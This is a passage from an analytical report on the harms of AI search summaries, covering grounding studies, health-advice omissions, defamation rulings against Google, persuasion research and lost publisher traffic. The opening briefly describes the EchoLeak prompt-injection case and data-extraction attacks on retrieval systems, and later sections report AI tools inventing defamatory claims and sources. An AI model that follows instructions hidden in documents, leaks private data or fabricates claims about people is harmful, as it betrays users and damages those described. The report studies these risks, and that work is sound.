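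An ordinary email search would have found the same message but would not have followed the instructions inside it. The risk therefore comes from having a model read the documents, even though the user sees only a summary.

The person asking can also cause a leak deliberately. Indira Saravanan and Fraser mention research on data extraction, in which someone questions a retrieval system to recover private material from its documents. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites several proposed defences, including differential privacy, which adds random noise so that an answer reveals little about any single record but also tends to make answers less accurate. In a company, the more basic precaution is to let the system search only files that the person asking is allowed to open, so that a junior employee can't get a summary of everyone's salaries. This restriction would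 not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee who asked the question was allowed to read everything that could have leaked.

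## Errors in summaries and who answers for them

Many errors in AI summaries arise when someone asks an ordinary question, the search component finds pages written in good faith, and the model writes something those pages do not support. These errors don't require an attacker, as EchoLeak did, or somebody to publish false pages first, as most of the false answers about Ukraine did.

Suppose a page about a migraine drug reads: "In a trial of 200 adults, a 50 mg tablet relieved migraine within two hours. People with heart disease should not take it." A summary could go wrong in four ways.

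| Fault | Summary | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| False | A 500 mg tablet relieved migraine within two hours. | The dose is ten times too high |
| Ungrounded | A 50 mg tablet relieved migraine, and it works best if taken early. | The page does not mention timing |
| Overgeneralised | The drug relieves migraine within two hours. | A result from 200 adults has become a rule for everyone |
| Missing warning | In a trial of 200 adults, a 50 mg tablet relieved migraine within two hours. | A reader with heart disease does not learn of the danger |

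The ungrounded sentence may be true. The summary that omits the warning is correct in every word, and it satisfies the fidelity premise as worded because it adds nothing that isn't on the page. The premise is reassuring only if it means that people who read the summary come away with the same message as people who read the page carefully. Most studies measure only one or two of these faults, so a good score on one is little evidence that a system avoids the others.

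### Correct answers without support

In the best-known test of AI Overviews, the AI start-up Oumi checked for false and ungrounded answers on behalf of the New York Times, which published the results in April 2026. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in each of two rounds, using SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) reports that 85% of the answers were correct when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote them and 91% when Gemini 3 did. But 37% of Gemini 2's correct answers and 56% of Gemini 3's were ungrounded.

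Multiplying these percentages gives the share of all answers in each group:

| Answer | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and grounded | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but ungrounded | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

So the newer model was right more often, but a reader who followed its links could confirm fewer of its answers. This may be because Gemini 3 answers more questions from what it learned in training and then cites pages on roughly the right subject, but Oumi's figures cannot show whether it does. The newspaper's standard for grounding, which Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026) quotes, was also strict, since a page that supported most of an answer would still have failed.

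Google said the study had "serious holes", objecting that the benchmark contains mistakes and that its questions do not resemble what people search for. Both objections have some merit. If a few per cent of the benchmark's answers are wrong, they could account for a good part of a 9% error rate. People also use Google much more often to find a shop's opening hours or a company's login page than to settle obscure points of fact. The objections do less to explain why correct answers became harder to confirm, because Oumi judged those answers against the pages Google had cited.

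Newspapers mostly reported the study as a count of errors. Google processes more than five trillion searches a year, and a year has 8,760 hours, so an error rate of 9% would give:

5,000,000,000,000 × 0.09 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 51 million wrong answers an hour

This is an upper bound, because it assumes that every search produces a summary and that ordinary searches go wrong as often as Oumi's did. Chandler assumes that half of searches show one, which lowers the figure to about 26 million. Even a hundredth of that would be a very large number, but most of the errors would do no damage, such as a wrong year for a singer's first album. The marginal risk also depends on what people would have believed if they had read the links instead, and Oumi had no comparison group that used only links.

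Popular Science's *Study* points out that a wrong answer may turn into a right one when the user repeats the search. Someone harmed by a summary may therefore be unable to show anyone else what it said.

### News and science

Short factual questions cannot reveal whether a summary has distorted a long article. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness, and 31% of answers had serious faults such as missing or misleading attributions. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. For example, some assistants still named Francis as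 pope after he had died. Some answers had both sourcing and accuracy problems.

Broadcasters are not neutral judges of these assistants, because they compete with them for readers. The products have also changed since the summer of 2025. The 45% is not comparable with Oumi's 9%, because an answer can have a significant sourcing problem without containing a false statement. In both studies, though, sourcing was a bigger weakness than factual accuracy. Poor sourcing matters more for news than for most subjects, because readers rely on the outlet's name to decide how much to believe a report.

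In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) studied overgeneralisation by ten language models. They compared the scope of the conclusions in 4,900 summaries with that of the original scientific texts. A typical fault was a change of tense, where a paper reported that a treatment *was* effective in the patients studied and the summary stated that it *is* effective. A fact-checker would see no obvious error in such a sentence, but a doctor could read it as covering patients whom the trial had excluded.

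Several of the models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of their summaries, even when the researchers had asked for accuracy. Asking for accuracy made the fault more common. The models' summaries also had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation that human-written summaries of the same research had (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The human baseline makes this comparison useful, because most accuracy studies lack one. People who write for a general audience drop qualifications too, but the experts in this study did so much less often. The newer models tended to do worse than the older ones, although Claude models did fairly well. All of the models have since been superseded, so the percentages may no longer hold.

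Readers like short, confident and readable prose, and companies tune their models partly on what readers like. Models tuned this way will tend to drop phrases such as "in this sample" or "among men over 60". If this tuning is the cause of overgeneralisation, the problem could persist while outright errors become rarer.

### Warnings that go missing

Lost qualifications matter most in medicine. In January 2026 the Guardian reported on Google's AI Overviews for health questions, which it had shown to doctors and charities. One overview wrongly advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said this was the reverse of the right advice, because such patients often struggle to keep up the weight they need for treatment. Another overview listed normal ranges for liver blood tests, with little about how they vary with age, sex and ethnicity. The numbers could all have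 come from respectable pages, but a person with serious liver disease might have taken a test result for normal and skipped a follow-up appointment.

Google replied that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and that reputable websites supported much of the information. It then removed the overviews for two of the questions about liver tests. The Guardian found that slightly reworded versions of those questions still produced summaries. A company that corrects errors one question at a time will probably always have this problem, because people phrase the same question in thousands of ways.

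Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) tested how often two Google features, AI Overviews and AI Mode, omit a referral to help. The American organisation, which rates media for families, set up accounts for imaginary users aged 11 and 15 and ran more than 2,600 searches and conversations between May and July 2026. Of 652 prompts about mental health, its researchers judged that 214 for each feature clearly called for a crisis line or a referral to a doctor. AI Overviews provided this help in 58% of those cases, missing about 90, and AI Mode provided it in 77%.

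The difference was widest for prompts about suicide. AI Mode gave a referral for 96% of them, while AI Overviews gave one for 71% of explicit prompts and roughly half of indirect ones. In one test, the user hinted at not being around much longer and asked how a parent could get into their email account. The overview explained the account settings. Those instructions may have been accurate, and an accuracy benchmark would have marked the answer as correct.

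Common Sense Media chose its own pass mark of 95% and wrote its prompts to call for a response, so the failure rates do not apply to children's searches in general. It also did not run a matching test of ordinary search results. Google already shows a crisis box above some of those, which would make the summaries look worse by comparison. But a plain list of links is not always safer, since AI Mode answered one indirect prompt with only links, some of which led to forums where people discuss suicidal thoughts. The gap between AI Mode and AI Overviews is easier to interpret, because it suggests that Google could make AI Overviews considerably safer with technology it already has. Google told Common Sense Media that it had made changes in response to some of the prompts, but the organisation had not checked them before publishing.

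### Whether readers check

The choice premise includes the claim that readers could have checked the answer, but few seem to. Chandler reports July 2025 figures from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, showing that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it did not. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits.

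Comparing the 8% and the 15% doesn't isolate the effect of summaries on people's behaviour, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than for others. Somebody who types the name of a bank wants the bank's website and will click on it whether or not a summary appears above it. The 1% doesn't depend on that comparison, but it probably overstates how often people verify an answer, since some of those who click want to read more. In Oumi's test, a reader who checked Gemini 3's correct answers would have found that the linked pages did not fully support more than half of them.

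People who do not click through from a summary do not necessarily believe it. They may ignore it, or already know enough to see that it is plausible. Experiments that measure what people conclude are therefore more informative than click rates.

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios. They asked what condition the patient might have and what the patient should do, on a scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or their usual source, which for most was a search engine.

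When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

The transcripts help explain the gap. Participants often left out important symptoms. The models often mentioned several conditions, and participants did not reliably pick the right one. Small differences in wording could also change the advice greatly. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

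The experiment used general chatbots from 2024, and participants worked from a script rather than their own symptoms, so the exact figures may not apply to a real patient using AI Mode today. It does undermine the inference, which companies and regulators are inclined to make, that a model is safe for people to use because it scores well on an exam. The evidence on marginal risk is mixed. On average, participants with a chatbot did no better than those with a search engine, but the search engine users also got many of the answers wrong.

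### The publisher and the scam

When a summary's description of someone harms them, they need to know whom to complain to. In January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an AI Overview that began by answering yes. The overview described the business as known for dubious practices, connected it with companies accused of luring people into subscriptions, listed the typical features of the scheme and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands.

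The publisher had no connection with those companies. The source Google cited for the overview was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it did not mention the publisher. The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not deal with complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still brought up much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the April hearing, the overview had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

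On 28 May 2026 the regional court, LG München I (2026), granted most of the injunction that the publisher and a subsidiary had requested. Google may not repeat the claims and can be fined up to €250,000 for each breach. It must also pay 80% of the court costs. The judges treated the overview as Google's own statement.

The judges' main reasons were that the overview presented the results in new words under new headings, with a direct "yes" at the start and recommendations at the end, and, more importantly, that it contained claims found on none of the linked pages. They also thought that if Google had shown only search results, the law firm's article would hardly have appeared, and certainly not as the leading source. In effect, they compared the summary with a page of links, found that the harm came from the summary, and rejected the fidelity premise for this case.

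### Why links have more protection

German courts had previously been lenient with search engines. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a search engine only makes other people's pages easier to find. It need not check them in advance, and must act only when it receives specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The court reasoned that nobody could use the internet without search engines, and that an operator cannot investigate whether billions of pages are true because it has no contact with their authors. In a 2013 case about autocomplete, the same court held Google responsible in principle for the suggestions its software generates, but only once it knows of the problem.

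Google argued that the same rule should cover AI Overviews. It said that the feature automatically displays other people's information, that the links make this clear, and that Google therefore does not adopt the content as its own. It added that the publisher's complaint had not shown an obvious violation. Customers had in fact complained on review sites about paid subscriptions that never arrived and about unfriendly service.

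LG München I rejected the comparison on every practical ground. People can use the internet without AI Overviews because the links are enough. Google can also check an overview without contacting anyone, by comparing it with its source pages. And if Google were not responsible, the victim might have nobody to sue, because the linked pages do not contain the false statement. The judges found nothing reliable on the review sites about subscription traps or links to the other companies.

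Google's lawyers also used a version of the choice premise, arguing that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI-generated text blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true but did not think it removed liability. German law already holds newspapers responsible for a false headline even if the article corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The judges saw an overview in the same way, as a complete statement that gives the reader no particular reason to look further. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to treat it as unreliable and open every link.

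Pew's click rates suggest that the judges were right about how people read. The judges' description of the page is more open to dispute, since Popular Science quotes small print under AI Overviews that advises users to "double-check responses". In the German version that the judges examined, a three-dot menu held further explanation, but few people who have already read an answer will open it.

The judges accepted that Google can invoke freedom of opinion, but they gave it less weight than usual because an algorithm produced the text and it did not express anyone's conviction.

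### How far the Munich ruling reaches

The ruling is narrower than headlines about Google's liability imply. It is a preliminary injunction, based partly on a sworn statement that the publisher had no ties to the other companies. It orders Google to stop, which under German law does not require proof of fault, and it awards no damages. The judges did not decide whether an operator has to check an overview before anyone complains, because Google had received two complaints.

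*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that the duty to check after a complaint may matter more in practice than the question of authorship. An operator can dismiss a complaint about search results if the violation is not obvious, but the Munich judges expected Google to compare an overview with its sources even in unclear cases. That seems modest compared with checking every summary in advance, and it would have solved the publisher's problem within days. But a business with deservedly bad reviews could complain about an accurate overview, and a cautious operator might delete it instead of spending an hour checking the sources.

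Google said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Four days after the Munich judgment, another regional court, in Berlin, took a different view of the same feature. A perfume company had objected that searches for imitations of its fragrances produced AI texts naming cheaper alternatives. According to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*, the Berlin judges regarded the texts as a "new search result format". They thought an average user would recognise the texts as information collected from other websites, and that Google had no "decisive influence" over the content.

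The rulings conflict on how ordinary people understand a summary, but the cases were quite different. The Berlin dispute was about trade marks and unfair competition, and the information about cheaper perfumes was already on other sites. In the Munich case, the damaging claim did not appear on any site. A higher court could uphold both results by treating an operator as a search engine for statements the sources support and as an author for the rest. Such a rule would follow the facts more closely than one based on layout or wording. But if anything like Oumi's figures held for ordinary searches, Google would also count as an author for a great many sentences under this rule.

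### Starbuck v. Google

In the United States, the main protection for search engines is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. A search engine that links to a libellous blog is therefore protected even after the victim complains, which makes the American protection stronger than the German one. But Section 230 only covers words that come from somebody else. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, takes the position that it does not protect AI-generated text.

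Robert Starbuck, a conservative American activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He listed 22 statements that Google's AI tools had produced about him over about two months. They included claims that he had committed sexual assault, taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and abused an ex-wife who does not exist. According to Starbuck, the tools also invented sources for these claims. He had complained publicly about an earlier Google chatbot in December 2023 and had written to the company's legal department twice in the weeks before the first of the 22 statements.

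Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not identified who read the statements, shown the state of mind the law requires, or shown damage. Its arguments did not include Section 230. Because Starbuck is a public figure, he must eventually prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Google also said it warns users about errors, so no reasonable reader would rely on the output.

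Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026. At this stage a Delaware judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and ask only whether the plaintiff could succeed, so the decision does not establish that Google defamed anyone. Adams also did not rule on whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google had accepted that it can for the purposes of the motion. The court will need evidence of what the warnings said and who saw them before it can decide their effect.

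Some of the allegations that survived look weak. Starbuck says Google's AI admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 people and having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. A chatbot does not normally have access to records of other people's conversations or to its designers' intentions, so it may well have made up both admissions, as it apparently did the ex-wife. Adams declined to assume that so early in the case. The letters to the legal department seem much stronger, because they could show that people at Google knew of the falsehoods and left them in place. But the court had not seen the letters and did not know which statements they listed.

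In an earlier case, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had been accused of embezzling money. Walters sued OpenAI and lost on the evidence in May 2025. According to Adams, the court relied on proof that the journalist had seen warnings about errors and had not believed the statement, and on the lack of evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect that particular falsehood. The main difference in Starbuck's case is that he says he warned Google beforehand.

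The American and German cases differ in what the claimant must prove about fault. The publisher in Munich did not have to prove what anyone at Google knew, because it only wanted the statement to stop. Starbuck has to show knowledge or recklessness, which is hard when software writes each answer afresh, since usually no employee has read the sentence before the user does. Private individuals generally have to meet a lower standard, such as negligence, so a local doctor falsely described as a convicted criminal might have a better case than a well-known activist.

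In both cases, the people who sued were also the ones the false text described. A cancer patient who follows wrong advice about food can't sue for defamation, because the advice isn't about the patient. The patient would have to claim that the company was negligent or its product defective, and show that the summary caused the harm. That could be difficult if the next search gives a different answer and the patient kept no copy of the first.

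## Effects on public belief and on the sources themselves

The cancer patient and the Munich publisher could each point to the answer that harmed them, but some harms can't be traced to a single answer. Even if a hundred million people read accurate summaries, public opinion could drift in a direction nobody chose, and the websites that supplied the facts could lose the income that paid for gathering them. Because the summaries would contain no false statements, readers would have no error to complain about and a court would have nothing to order Google to remove.

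The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of such effects in "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936). He stressed that the unforeseen results of purposeful action need not be bad, and he named five causes of them. People may not know enough to foresee a result. They may make an error, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so much that they ignore other consequences, a cause Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They may feel bound by their values to act regardless of the consequences. Finally, a public prediction may change the behaviour it predicts.

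The first three of Merton's causes (ignorance, error and a focus on immediate interests) fit AI summaries well. Nobody knows how a change in wording affects opinion across a country. Google has long said that its features send readers to websites, which was probably true of links but may not be true of summaries. A person with a question wants the answer now and gives little thought to the future of the website that holds it. Publishers have been warning about lost visits for years, so "unintended" now describes these effects better than Merton's "unanticipated".

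### Selection, order and framing

A summary that reduces twelve web pages to a hundred words has to leave out most of their content. The writer, human or machine, chooses which facts to include, which to put first and how to word them. Each choice can sway a reader even when every sentence is true and supported by the sources. For example, people tend to react differently when told that nine in ten patients survive an operation than when told that one in ten dies, although the two statements mean the same thing.

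In 2015, before AI summaries, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported five experiments on how the order of search results affects voters' preferences, in "The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections". The 4,556 participants were undecided voters in the United States and India, who researched candidates on a mock search engine. Everyone could read the same pages, but the researchers randomly varied whether pages favouring one candidate ranked first. Biased rankings increased the favoured candidate's support by 20% or more, and many participants did not notice the bias. The increase is relative, so a 20% rise would take a candidate from 50 supporters in a hundred to 60. Many of the American participants were judging candidates in an Australian election and knew almost nothing about them, so the effect is probably smaller on people who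 follow a campaign at home.

In a similar test of summaries, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*) showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four of the twelve results on each page stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Some participants also saw a summary of about a hundred words, which GPT-4o had written from those results under instructions to mention only the benefits or only the harms. All the information in the summaries was already on the page.

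Afterwards participants rated the product or policy on a six-point scale. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who read about benefits rated it 0.375 points higher, and those who read about harms rated it 0.398 points lower. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary. Two readers with identical search results but opposite summaries would therefore differ on average by

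0.375 + 0.398 ≈ 0.77 points

or about half a standard deviation. Summaries about harms also changed what people said they would do and which policies they supported, whereas the effects of summaries about benefits on these two measures were too small to distinguish from chance.

This is the clearest evidence that a summary can be faithful to its sources without being neutral. It is weaker evidence of how far Google's summaries sway people in practice, because Xu and colleagues made the summaries one-sided on purpose, participants could not click on the results, and the whole session typically took under five minutes. The study also did not check whether the new attitudes lasted until the next day. Moving a summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes, mainly for summaries about harms, but made no clear difference to intentions or policy views.

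### Persuasion by facts

Summaries consist mostly of facts, and facts appear to be what makes AI systems persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the models to argue for a set position using one of eight randomly assigned strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values.

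Providing many facts and pieces of evidence was the most persuasive strategy. It moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a model that was simply told to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. A month after one set of conversations, a little over a third of the effect remained.

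The model also shifted the views of participants who only read a 200-word message from it. Hackenburg and colleagues report that talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than reading did, a 41% advantage, which implies that the message alone moved them by about 7 points (2.94 ÷ 0.41). Some AI summaries are almost as long, although the message was written to persuade and most summaries are not.

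The most persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When researchers told a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what made the models persuasive. When researchers told a model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Correcting every error might therefore leave most of the persuasive effect in place.

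Hackenburg and colleagues thought such systems might eventually surpass the best human persuaders, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since reported that result for written conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubted that many people would have long political discussions with a chatbot unless they were paid. That doubt is reasonable for chatbots but applies less to summaries in search results, which take seconds to read and reach people who were not looking for a discussion.

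### What people learn from a summary

A summary may also affect how well people understand a subject. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested this in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, reported in "Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning" (2025). In a typical experiment, people learned about a practical topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from either a language model or ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for someone else.

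People who had used the model felt they had learned less. Their advice was less detailed and less original, and readers were less willing to follow it. These differences remained when both groups received the same core facts, and when the model's answer included links. Melumad and Yun think this is because people who read several pages learn partly by having to compare and connect them.

Most questions arguably don't justify reading the sources. Someone who wants to know how deep to plant beans loses nothing by skipping three pages on soil. But losing the understanding that comes from such reading would matter in subjects where people later have to judge for themselves, such as a chronic illness or a referendum. It would also make them worse at noticing errors in the next summary.

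### One reader and a million readers

The effects described so far are on individual readers, and most are modest. The effect on a population also depends on whether the answers all lean the same way.

Suppose a million people ask about fluoride in drinking water, and each answer moves its reader by two points on a 100-point scale. If each answer is equally likely to lean for or against, independently of the others, the movements almost cancel, and average opinion typically shifts by about

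2 ÷ √1,000,000 = 0.002 points

If all the answers lean the same way, average opinion shifts by the full two points, a thousand times as much, even though no individual is more persuaded. A test that examines one answer at a time, and finds each accurate and only mildly slanted, could therefore miss the effect entirely.

The example exaggerates the contrast with the past. Many people who searched for fluoride in 2015 clicked on the same top result, and readers of a national newspaper have always been exposed to the same slant. AI answers also vary more than the example suggests, both between attempts and with small changes in the wording of the question.

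Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, in *Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, studied what Google returns when a search's wording reveals what the searcher already believes. For a week in January 2026, they collected results on two conspiracy theories. One is that the trails behind aircraft are secret attempts to alter the weather. The other is that "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea about having shops and schools close to home, are a plot to control residents. Some searches were neutral, and others used loaded terms such as "15 minute city segregation".

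The loaded searches produced noticeably different summaries. Most still rejected the conspiracy theory, though often by calling it misinformation without explaining why. Summaries about the older aircraft theory rarely mentioned the conspiracy. On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the summaries presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. A Google spokesperson said the feature aims to match web content "to the words in your query". This matching is also the problem, because two neighbours who disagree about a planning proposal may each get a summary based on their own assumptions, which would push them apart rather than towards one view.

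Kasianenko and colleagues examined only what the summaries contained, not whether anyone believed them. They also found that the ordinary links were not a safe alternative, because the loaded searches returned YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories.

There is good evidence that AI can also correct false beliefs. In "Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI" (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave evidence against the theory. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of the model's claims and rated nearly all of them true. A short summary would presumably change beliefs less than a conversation that answers a person's own reasons, but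 summaries reach far more people.

Uniformity helps when the shared answer is right. If every search for a link between vaccines and autism produces an accurate summary, millions of people who might have landed on a bad page will read that instead. Uniformity is dangerous when the shared answer is wrong, or when there is no single right answer and the summary favours one anyway. Fewer people will then have read a different answer, so fewer can notice the problem. This is a stronger reason for wanting several competing assistants, as LeCun does, than the worry that any one of them is especially biased.

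### From fewer visits to poorer sources

The second kind of harm affects the pages that summaries draw on. Suppose a gardening website pays a botanist to write about green potatoes and earns the money back from advertising. The argument that AI summaries will damage it has four steps:

1. Readers get the answer from the summary, so fewer visit the site.
2. With fewer visits, the site earns less from advertising and subscriptions.
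3. With less income, it publishes fewer new pages and stops updating old ones.
4. Later summaries have poorer sources to draw on.

If the fourth step makes summaries worse without sending readers back to the websites, nothing corrects the decline.

Google disputes the first step. It says summaries make search more useful, so people search more and discover pages they would otherwise have missed. Research on Google News, cited in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026), gives this some support. Publishers had also accused Google News of taking their readers, but when it shut down in Spain, visits to Spanish news sites fell. However, Google News mainly sent readers to articles, whereas a summary can give them what they want without a click, so assuming the old result still holds may be the kind of error Merton described.

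Their own study measures the effect on Wikipedia. Google introduced AI Overviews to all American users in May 2024 but had not made them standard in Germany or France by the end of that year. English Wikipedia has many American readers, so its visits from search engines should have fallen relative to those of the German edition if the summaries were keeping people away. The researchers compared 499,927 articles that exist in both languages:

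| Edition | Monthly search visits per article, December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | 84.3% |
| German | 624 | 557 | 89.2% |

A simple comparison of before and after would blame AI Overviews for a fall of nearly 16% in the English edition. But the German edition lost almost 11% without them, perhaps because of the season or the growth of chatbots. Dividing one share by the other removes whatever affected both editions equally:

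0.843 ÷ 0.892 ≈ 0.945

which is a fall of about 5.5%. The same comparison with French gives 4.8%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month. (The figure of about 15% that *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) gives for English Wikipedia apparently comes from an earlier version of this research.)

About 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States. If the summaries had no effect on the rest, the fall among Americans would be around 14% (5.45% ÷ 0.4), and larger for searches that displayed a summary. The method wrongly attributes to AI Overviews anything else that affected readers of the English edition more than readers of the German and French editions from May 2024, such as a faster switch to ChatGPT.

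A randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, avoids that problem. It ran for two weeks with 1,000 users and found that AI Overviews substantially reduced clicks on ordinary links. The volunteers may not be typical of Google's users, but the experiment confirms the direction of the effect. Together the two studies are strong evidence for the first step, at least for pages that answer factual questions. However, discussion on Reddit increased, possibly because AI Overviews link to it so often.

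Publishers' own figures are weaker evidence about cause. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a survey by the trade association Digital Content Next found that, over eight weeks in mid-2025, visits from Google to members' sites were down by a median of 10% from a year earlier. Twice as many publishers reported a fall as a rise. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, also found that visits to news sites dropped after May 2024. But Google made a large change to its ranking system in August 2024, and neither set of figures can be used to separate the effect of that change from the effect of AI Overviews.

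### Income, new pages and volunteers

There is less evidence for the later steps. A site that sells advertising loses revenue roughly in proportion to the visits it loses, so most could survive a fall of 5% but not one of 40%. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but its donors and editors come from its readers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported in October 2025 that human visits were about 8% lower than a year earlier, and warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors.

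Research on newspapers does not so far support the third step. Zhao and Berman found no cut in newsroom hiring after ChatGPT's release, and the share of job advertisements for editorial staff rose. Publishers did not produce more text, but they added images and interactive features, which a language model cannot easily reproduce. This suggests that publishers adapt before they shrink. However, the main analysis ends in May 2024, just as AI Overviews arrived, so it does not cover what publishers did once the larger losses began.

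About three quarters of large publishers also tried to protect themselves by blocking AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. In the six weeks after doing so, they had about 7% fewer visits than publishers that had not. Zhao and Berman think the most likely reason is that chatbots stopped mentioning them. A publisher that withholds its pages may therefore lose readers to competitors that don't, even if all publishers would be better off withholding their pages together.

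The best evidence for the third step comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. The new pages in this case are the questions and answers that users post. In "Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms" (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was little help at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. The number of posts fell at every level of quality, so the site was not just losing duplicate questions.

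This study has the same strengths and weaknesses as the one on Wikipedia, but it examines a chatbot rather than search summaries. It still shows that a system that only answers questions can reduce the number of answers available publicly. A programmer who asks ChatGPT about an error message gets help in private, so the next person with that error finds no page about it.

Nobody has measured the fourth step, in which worse sources lead to worse summaries. This could happen, for example, if more topics become data voids. If a local newspaper closes, false claims about the town's council or hospital may go unanswered for months instead of hours, and an AI system searching for information will find only those claims.

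### Training on generated text

Models may also get worse as the web fills with text that other models wrote. The best-known demonstration is "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" (2024), in which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this effect model collapse. They trained a small language model on text from Wikipedia, trained a second on the first one's output, a third on the second's, and so on. Rare facts and phrasings disappeared first, because each model underproduced what it had seldom seen, and after several generations the output was largely nonsense.

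The main reply is that nobody trains models this way. In the experiment, generated text mostly or entirely replaced the original, whereas on the real web it piles up beside what people wrote. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the two situations in "Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" (2024). For a simple statistical model, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, n, if each generation's data replaces the last. If the data accumulate, the error after n generations is at most

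1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the original error. This sum never exceeds π²/6 ≈ 1.64, however many generations follow. Experiments with small language models showed a similar difference. Developers also filter their training data, and models have kept improving while generated text spread.

Outright collapse therefore looks unlikely. The replies are less reassuring about facts that nobody has recorded yet, such as the outcome of next year's drug trial or council meeting. Old text does not contain these facts, however well it is preserved, so somebody still has to find them out and publish them.

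### The Chegg and Penske suits

Two companies sued Google in an American court in 2025 to stop what they saw as the start of this loop. Chegg sells study help to students, and Penske Media owns magazines including Rolling Stone, Billboard and Variety. Both sued under antitrust law, which forbids companies to abuse a dominant position. They argued that publishers need to appear in Google Search, so Google can make them hand over their articles for AI Overviews without payment, and that the summaries then take the publishers' readers. The Columbia Journalism Review describes Penske's use of antitrust law as a new approach, after judges had ruled against authors in copyright cases involving Anthropic and Meta.

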